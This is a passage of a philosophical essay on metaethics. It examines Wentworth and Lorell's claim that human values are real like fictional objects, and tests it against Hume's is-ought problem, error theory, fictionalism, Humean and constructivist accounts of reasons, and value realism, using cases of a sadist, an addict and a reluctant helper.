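Wentworth and Lorell could also answer that they were asking how an agent gets evidence about its goals, which is a question about learning. A machine that estimates its values and acts on the estimate doesn't need to believe that it ought to. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that if we had to state every step of our reasoning as a premise, we could never reach a conclusion. So Ana may go straight from "I value solitude" to booking a cabin. This explains what she does, but a kleptomaniac may go just as directly from an urge to a theft, and we can still ask whether he should. On this reading, reward solves Wentworth and Lorell's puzzle about learning but doesn't solve Hume's problem.

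A bolder answer is that all reasoning needs assumptions. Nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will resemble the past, and we don't consider astronomy less credible for that. Perhaps "people have some reason to pursue what they value" is an equally respectable assumption. It is plausible when someone values solitude. But many people reject it when someone values cruelty, whereas nearly everyone relies on the assumption about the future all the time.

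The economist Robin Hanson denies that values need special treatment. In *Values Are Facts*, he lists three kinds of facts about values: which values best fit a creature's actions, which best fit its attitudes towards actions, and which are implied by a community's approval and disapproval. He isn't sure what someone could mean by "true real values" beyond these. A reader objected that he conflates facts about what people value with facts about what is valuable.

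In a society whose members keep slaves, feel comfortable about it and praise one another for it, all three kinds of facts favour slavery, yet a member could sensibly wonder whether slavery is wrong. G. E. Moore used questions like this in 1903 to argue that "good" doesn't mean the same as any psychological description. His argument is less decisive than it looks, because people could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it is. But it does show that Hanson needs an argument that being valuable is the same as being valued, not just a list of facts about what people value.

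### Nothing wrong and nothing valued

In 1977, J. L. Mackie argued that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no such facts. This view is called error theory. He thought that calling something good implies that it has "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone who recognised its goodness would have a reason to pursue it, whatever they wanted. Such a property, he argued, would be unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a strange faculty to detect it. He also thought that moral codes differ between societies mainly because people approve of the way of life they grew up in.

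Mackie's objection to built-in demands is about what is good or right as such, while Wentworth and Lorell's thesis is about what a particular agent values. "Ana values solitude" doesn't imply that solitude would attract anyone else, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Someone can accept both positions, either one, or neither.

| | Values are real as Harry Potter is real | They are not |
|---|---|---|
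| **There are no moral facts** | The sadist values cruelty, and cruelty isn't wrong | His rewards fit no valuation, and cruelty isn't wrong |
| **There are moral facts** | The sadist values cruelty, and cruelty is wrong | His rewards fit no valuation, and cruelty is wrong |

Moral fictionalism is also a different view from Wentworth and Lorell's thesis, despite the similar wording. Richard Joyce accepts error theory but argues in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that people may benefit from continuing to talk and think as if some acts were wrong. He compares this to a man who tells himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups. Skipping the fiftieth would make little difference, but if he lets himself stop at forty-nine, he will soon stop doing sit-ups altogether. Similarly, someone who thinks of stealing as simply forbidden may resist a temptation that he would give in to if he relied on a careful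 calculation of his interests.

Joyce recommends a change, while Mark Kalderon argues in *Moral Fictionalism* (2005) that people who make moral claims already don't believe them literally. Part of his evidence is that when people disagree about morality with someone just as reasonable and well informed, they often feel no duty to reexamine the question, though they would if they disagreed about a fact.

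Joyce could hold that a person's values are ordinary brain states. His recommendation makes sense only if people have interests for the fiction to protect, so it fits better with real values than with fictional ones. Conversely, someone who believes that cruelty is literally wrong can agree with Wentworth and Lorell about what the sadist's values are.

Bart Streumer argues for a broader error theory, which would affect the argument more. He claims that there are no reasons of any kind, including reasons to do what one wants. If he is right, Ana could value solitude exactly as Wentworth and Lorell describe and have no reason to seek it.

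### The sadist's reason

Wentworth's essay describes values and also gives advice about them. He thinks that what communities teach people to value, which he calls "goodness", is a mixture. Rules against stealing help build trust, which benefits everyone, while rules about obeying one's elders look suspiciously convenient for the elders. He recommends keeping the useful rules and dropping the rest. He also warns against imitating Albert, an imaginary man who rejects everything he was taught, does whatever feels good, and ends up broke, friendless or in prison.

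In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, Wentworth (2025) compares rejecting "Goodness" to leaving a religion. People can keep the laws against murder without accepting that it was righteous for the ancient Israelites to kill everyone in Jericho. One reader asked how anyone could extract the good parts, since the moral ideas that dominate a society have beaten their rivals and a selection of the pleasant ones might not survive the same competition.

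This advice is about what people should do, so it needs the premise that was missing from Ana's case. A reader of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* tested that premise with the example of a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, although his parents and everyone else taught him that it is wrong. The reader suggested that, on Wentworth's view, the sadist should follow this teaching only if doing so lets him torture more animals in the long run.

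Wentworth replied that there are practical reasons for restraint, because other people care about animals and he would probably want to stay friends with them. He also accepted that in a stronger version of the case, where nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should torture lots of them according to their own values. He thinks people find this controversial mostly because they want their own values to be the one true good.

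If "should" here means only "should according to their values", his claim is close to a truism and doesn't recommend that anyone be cruel. Another reader took the essay this way, as instructions for being effective. This reader would want a sadist to make do with simulated animals and would want others to stop him from hurting real ones. But this reading also weakens Wentworth's advice, because "Pay attention to your actual values" becomes only advice on how Ana can serve her values, just as a guide to etiquette is advice on how to be polite.

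He could say that the advice needs no further authority because most people already want what they value. It is useful to them in the way that directions to a station are useful to people who want to catch a train. That seems right, though it means the sadist would get equally good advice on pursuing what he values.

Wentworth accepts something close to this. When a reader asked about a version of Albert who breaks the rules and gains at somebody else's expense, Wentworth said that most people don't enjoy hurting others. He would tell the exceptions that he hopes they fulfil their values, and also that he will try to stop them. Another reader called this incoherent and said they would prefer society to trick sociopaths out of pursuing their values. Wentworth answered that he has a very strong preference against misleading people about what they value. His position is coherent, just as it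 is coherent for a chess player to explain a rule to an opponent and then try to win. But it gives a sadist no reason to stop, and many people think the sadist has one even if nobody can make him stop.

The reader who wrote *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* cites Wentworth's essay as an example of what that piece warns against. The piece compares theories about the nature of morality to home-made encryption, which anyone may invent but nobody should rely on until others have examined it thoroughly. The comparison has some force here because the essay tells ordinary readers to discard part of their moral education, and its argument for doing so depends on an undefended premise.

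### Goodness as a bargain

Abram Demski (*In Defense of Goodness*, 2025) agrees with Wentworth that what people call good differs from what they value, but disagrees that people should discard whatever isn't useful to them. He argues that the brain probably contains several learning systems with different reward signals, so even one person's values are a compromise among them. For example, someone may refuse heroin even though he is sure he would enjoy it, because he doesn't want the enjoyment to change his values.

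In Demski's view, goodness is a settlement of the same kind among many people. "I like this" and "this is good" can both express a preference, but the second invites anyone who disagrees to object. Over time, the objections produce a settlement that no individual chose. Two groups in conflict can argue about what is good and form a larger group. People already include animals' interests in the settlement and might one day include those of extraterrestrials.

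Ana already lets some of her inclinations give way to others, and belonging to a group requires the same on a larger scale. This comparison offers her a reason to respect goodness regardless of how she feels at the moment. But it is imperfect, because Ana benefits from a compromise among her own inclinations, while a compromise among many people can leave her worse off.

Wentworth replied that no such bargaining takes place, and that moral claims succeed because they spread, sometimes even when this harms everyone involved. He grants that it would be useful to have a word for what a fair process would produce, but says that no such process exists and that "good" has too many other associations. He is probably right that outrage spreads more widely than fairness. Demski could accept this and still say that people use the word "good" to argue their way towards something fairer, as when they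 complain that an existing rule is unjust.

Wei Dai, another reader, objected to Demski's suggestion that the bargaining discovers what is good. Suppose Ana wants a field to become a garden, her neighbour wants a car park, and the town divides the field in proportion to their bargaining power. If they are equally powerful, each gets half. If a lucky investment then doubles Ana's power, the garden gets two thirds. If goodness is whatever the bargain produces, her investment has changed what is good. Most people who think morality is discovered would find this very strange.

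The bargain doesn't clearly help with Wentworth's world of sadists either. Animals can't negotiate, so if every human enjoyed hurting them, nobody would bargain on their behalf, and the bargain might permit the cruelty, as Wentworth said it would.

### The reluctant shopper and the unwilling addict

One reader values helping sick friends but finds the thought of shopping for one annoying. This example is the hardest for Wentworth to answer against the complaint that he describes desires and calls them values. Wentworth could say that this reader doesn't really value helping, but the reader anticipated this reply and called it an odd use of the word "value".

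A footnote in Wentworth's essay suggests a better answer. When he imagines having a mathematical theory of how minds work, he first feels a slight aversion, because he has tried to build one and failed. When he sets aside the effort and imagines the finished theory, he feels the longing. The reader might likewise feel nothing for the shopping but a lot for the friend's recovery. This would cover most cases of grudging kindness. It doesn't cover someone who is too tired or depressed to feel anything even for the friend's recovery, but who still reasonably thinks he should go.

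Gary Watson distinguished desiring from valuing in 1975. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without thinking it worth doing. For Watson, a person's values are what he would calmly and honestly say makes a life good. His actions can fail to express them, because what moves him can differ from what he judges worthwhile. By this standard, the reader values helping his friend but has little desire to do it.

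Harry Frankfurt had drawn a similar distinction in 1971 using only desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and he sides with the second desire. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so its subject matter can't explain why it has more authority than the craving. This is fair, but Watson's own account raises a similar question. If the squash player's judgement came from his upbringing, Wentworth would ask why the upbringing should outrank the urge.

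A reader raised a harder case by comparing a heroin addict with a gay man, each living in a society that condemns what he longs for. Both are ashamed, and both may wish the longing would disappear. Wentworth's contrast between longing and teaching applies to both men in the same way. The reader thinks they differ because the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is wrong.

Frankfurt's account alone can't distinguish the addict from the gay man, since both side against their desires. Watson mentions a man who regards his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil, and would say that the man desires sex but doesn't value it. The reader would say that such a man has misunderstood himself. One way to support the reader is to look at the beliefs behind the shame. If the gay man stopped believing in the devil, or stopped expecting his love to harm anyone, he might no longer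 object to it. The addict objects to his desire because of what heroin does to his health and his family, and he would still object after checking the facts carefully. This resembles Lewis's test of what people would want to want under ideal conditions. The argument would fail for a man whose shame did not depend on any belief.

Wentworth is inconsistent about how drugs affect an addict's values. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, which he wrote with Lorell, treats a drug rush as a misleading reward, so the addict may never have valued heroin. In a later discussion, he says that drugs can overwrite people's values. He adds that people usually want to avoid such changes beforehand, but once a change has happened, they have no particular reason of their own to undo it. If heroin has overwritten an addict's values, this reasoning gives him no reason to quit, which is hard to believe of someone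 who desperately wants to. The earlier position gives the better answer, provided we can tell which rewards are misleading.

### Reasons that come from desires

The simplest way to supply the missing premise is to say that desires create reasons. Mark Schroeder, who follows Hume on this point, imagines Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates it. There will be dancing at a party, so Ronnie has a reason to go and Bradley has a reason to stay away. The party is the same for both, so it is natural to conclude that their reasons differ because their desires do.

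Humeans don't have to accept that every desire gives someone a reason to act. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. Williams denied that the man has a reason to drink what is in the bottle, because he wants to drink it only because of a false belief. The woman who took up a pursuit that she found dull also had a false belief, although hers was partly about herself. A Humean could say that she had a reason to try the pursuit and find out, but no reason to do it for its own sake. Wentworth and Lorell's account would then help explain what she was trying to find out.

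On the Humean view, it matters a great deal whether values are like fictional objects, because a desire has to exist to give someone a reason to act. Its object need not exist, since a person can really want ghosts to be happy. Hamlet's desire for revenge on Claudius gives no actual person a reason to attack anyone. If Ana's love of solitude existed only in the way that Hamlet's desire does, it would give her no reason to book a cabin. A Humean would have to appeal to something else, such as her present inclination or her estimate of her values. The problem disappears if her brain realises her values, but then the fifth premise of Wentworth and Lorell's argument is false.

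Critics of the Humean view doubt that desires create reasons even when they are real. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want music or news, and he sees nothing good about having the radios on. He seems to have no reason to turn on the next one. A valuation that ranks having radios on highly might describe his behaviour very briefly, and perhaps his rewards as well, so we can't use compression to distinguish him from someone who has a reason.

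The other difficulty is that a Humean has to grant the sadist some reason to torture animals, although it might be very weak. Schroeder denies that a stronger desire always provides a weightier reason, so he can say that the sadist's great pleasure provides almost no reason to torture. This is less shocking than Wentworth's reply, but Schroeder then needs an account of weight that doesn't depend on how much people want things.

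### Reasons that come from a standpoint

Sharon Street also holds that reasons depend on the agent, but she starts from judgements about reasons, whereas Humeans start from desires. In her view, roughly, something is a reason for Ana if the judgement that it is one would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of all Ana's other judgements about reasons. Suppose Ana thinks she must catch the nine o'clock train, knows she has to leave now to catch it, and denies that she has any reason to leave now. We can tell from her own standpoint that something has gone wrong, without consulting any fact outside it.

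Street's account handles the reluctant shopper well. The shopper has a reason to go, however annoyed he feels, because his judgement that he should help his friend fits with much else he thinks about friendship. The account also differs from Wentworth's on moral teaching. If the sadist has come to accept what his parents taught him, the teaching is part of his standpoint and counts against his cruelty. Wentworth would count it only if it also stirred the right feelings.

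Street accepts that an imaginary Caligula who cares only about making others suffer, and whose judgements are perfectly consistent, would have every reason to be cruel. She adds that he would be very unlike any human being, and that people misjudge the example because they picture an ordinary man with other concerns. These points make the conclusion easier to accept, but they don't change it.

Street's account is much less affected by the possibility that values might be like fictional objects. Even if there are no reasons independent of Ana's standpoint, she can be wrong about her reasons because she has overlooked something else she thinks, just as a reader can be wrong about Harry because she has overlooked another passage in the novel. One difference is that a reader can put the novel aside altogether. Ana can question any one of her judgements, but if she set them all aside at once,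 she would have no basis for deciding what she had reason to do.

However, on this view Ana's reasons come from her judgements, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's values summarise her rewards. If she thinks carefully and decides that her rewards are a poor guide to how to live, then on Street's account she should follow that judgement. Her values, in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, would then be facts about her that she has no reason to act on. So Street's account does not need values in their sense to be real, but it makes those values optional.

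### Reasons that come from the things people value

Realists about value think that things are worth pursuing in themselves, and that people discover this worth. Most make an exception for matters of personal taste. Thomas Nagel wrote that it would be "dotty" to look for the source of such value outside people's own attitudes. Kirwin (2023) argues in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that realists don't need the exception. She aims only to show that realism can allow people to value different things without anyone being wrong, not to prove that realism is true.

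Kirwin describes several people who enter a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the paper bin. A botanist notices rare orchids from Borneo on the windowsill, and a private detective looking for a missing girl notices that someone has cleaned the room suspiciously well. They notice different things because they know about different things, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin thinks people have similar kinds of expertise about value. Ronnie is good at appreciating dancing, and Ana may be good at appreciating solitude. Someone who can't enjoy either is missing something but, like a colour-blind person, hasn't made a mistake.

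This fits some changes of taste well. When Kirwin came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that they had always been luminous and that she had previously seen only big red squares. She has also lost some of her ability to appreciate things. She used to enjoy difficult foreign films, but now that work tires her, she prefers reruns of crime dramas and knows the films' value mainly from memory. She admits that such experiences don't prove realism.

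Kirwin also uses the idea to answer Frankfurt, who wrote that his children are valuable to him because he loves them. She reverses the explanation. In her view, children are already wonderful, and being a parent puts someone in a good position to see what is wonderful about their own.

On her account, Ronnie's and Bradley's reasons still depend on their attitudes, because those attitudes are abilities to recognise different kinds of value. But the reasons ultimately rest on the value itself. People can even have reasons based on value that they can't appreciate. For example, someone who is bored by opera shouldn't throw away a ticket that a friend would enjoy. That reason doesn't come from any reward the person gets from opera, although Wentworth could trace it to the person's concern for the friend.

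If Kirwin is right, Ana's rewards are evidence about solitude as well as about Ana, just as a wine taster's pleasure is evidence about both the wine and his palate. It would then matter a lot if the rewards depicted something fictional. Kirwin also describes a student who enters the study and sees small pink elephants dancing among the plants. He has no special expertise about elephants. If there is nothing good about solitude for Ana to recognise, her rewards give her no more reason to act than his elephants give him, even if a single valuation summarises her rewards well.

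A realist, unlike Street and the Humeans, can therefore say that if there is nothing good about an animal's pain, the sadist's pleasure reveals no value and he has no reason to cause the pain. But it is hard to know that his pleasure is like the elephants while Ana's is like the orchids. Street argued in 2006 that evolution shaped what people care about, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to values that exist independently of them. Kirwin points out that expertise often begins with an accident, such as being born with sharp hearing. But we can check a person's hearing with instruments, whereas a realist can check Ana's judgement of solitude only against other judgements about value.
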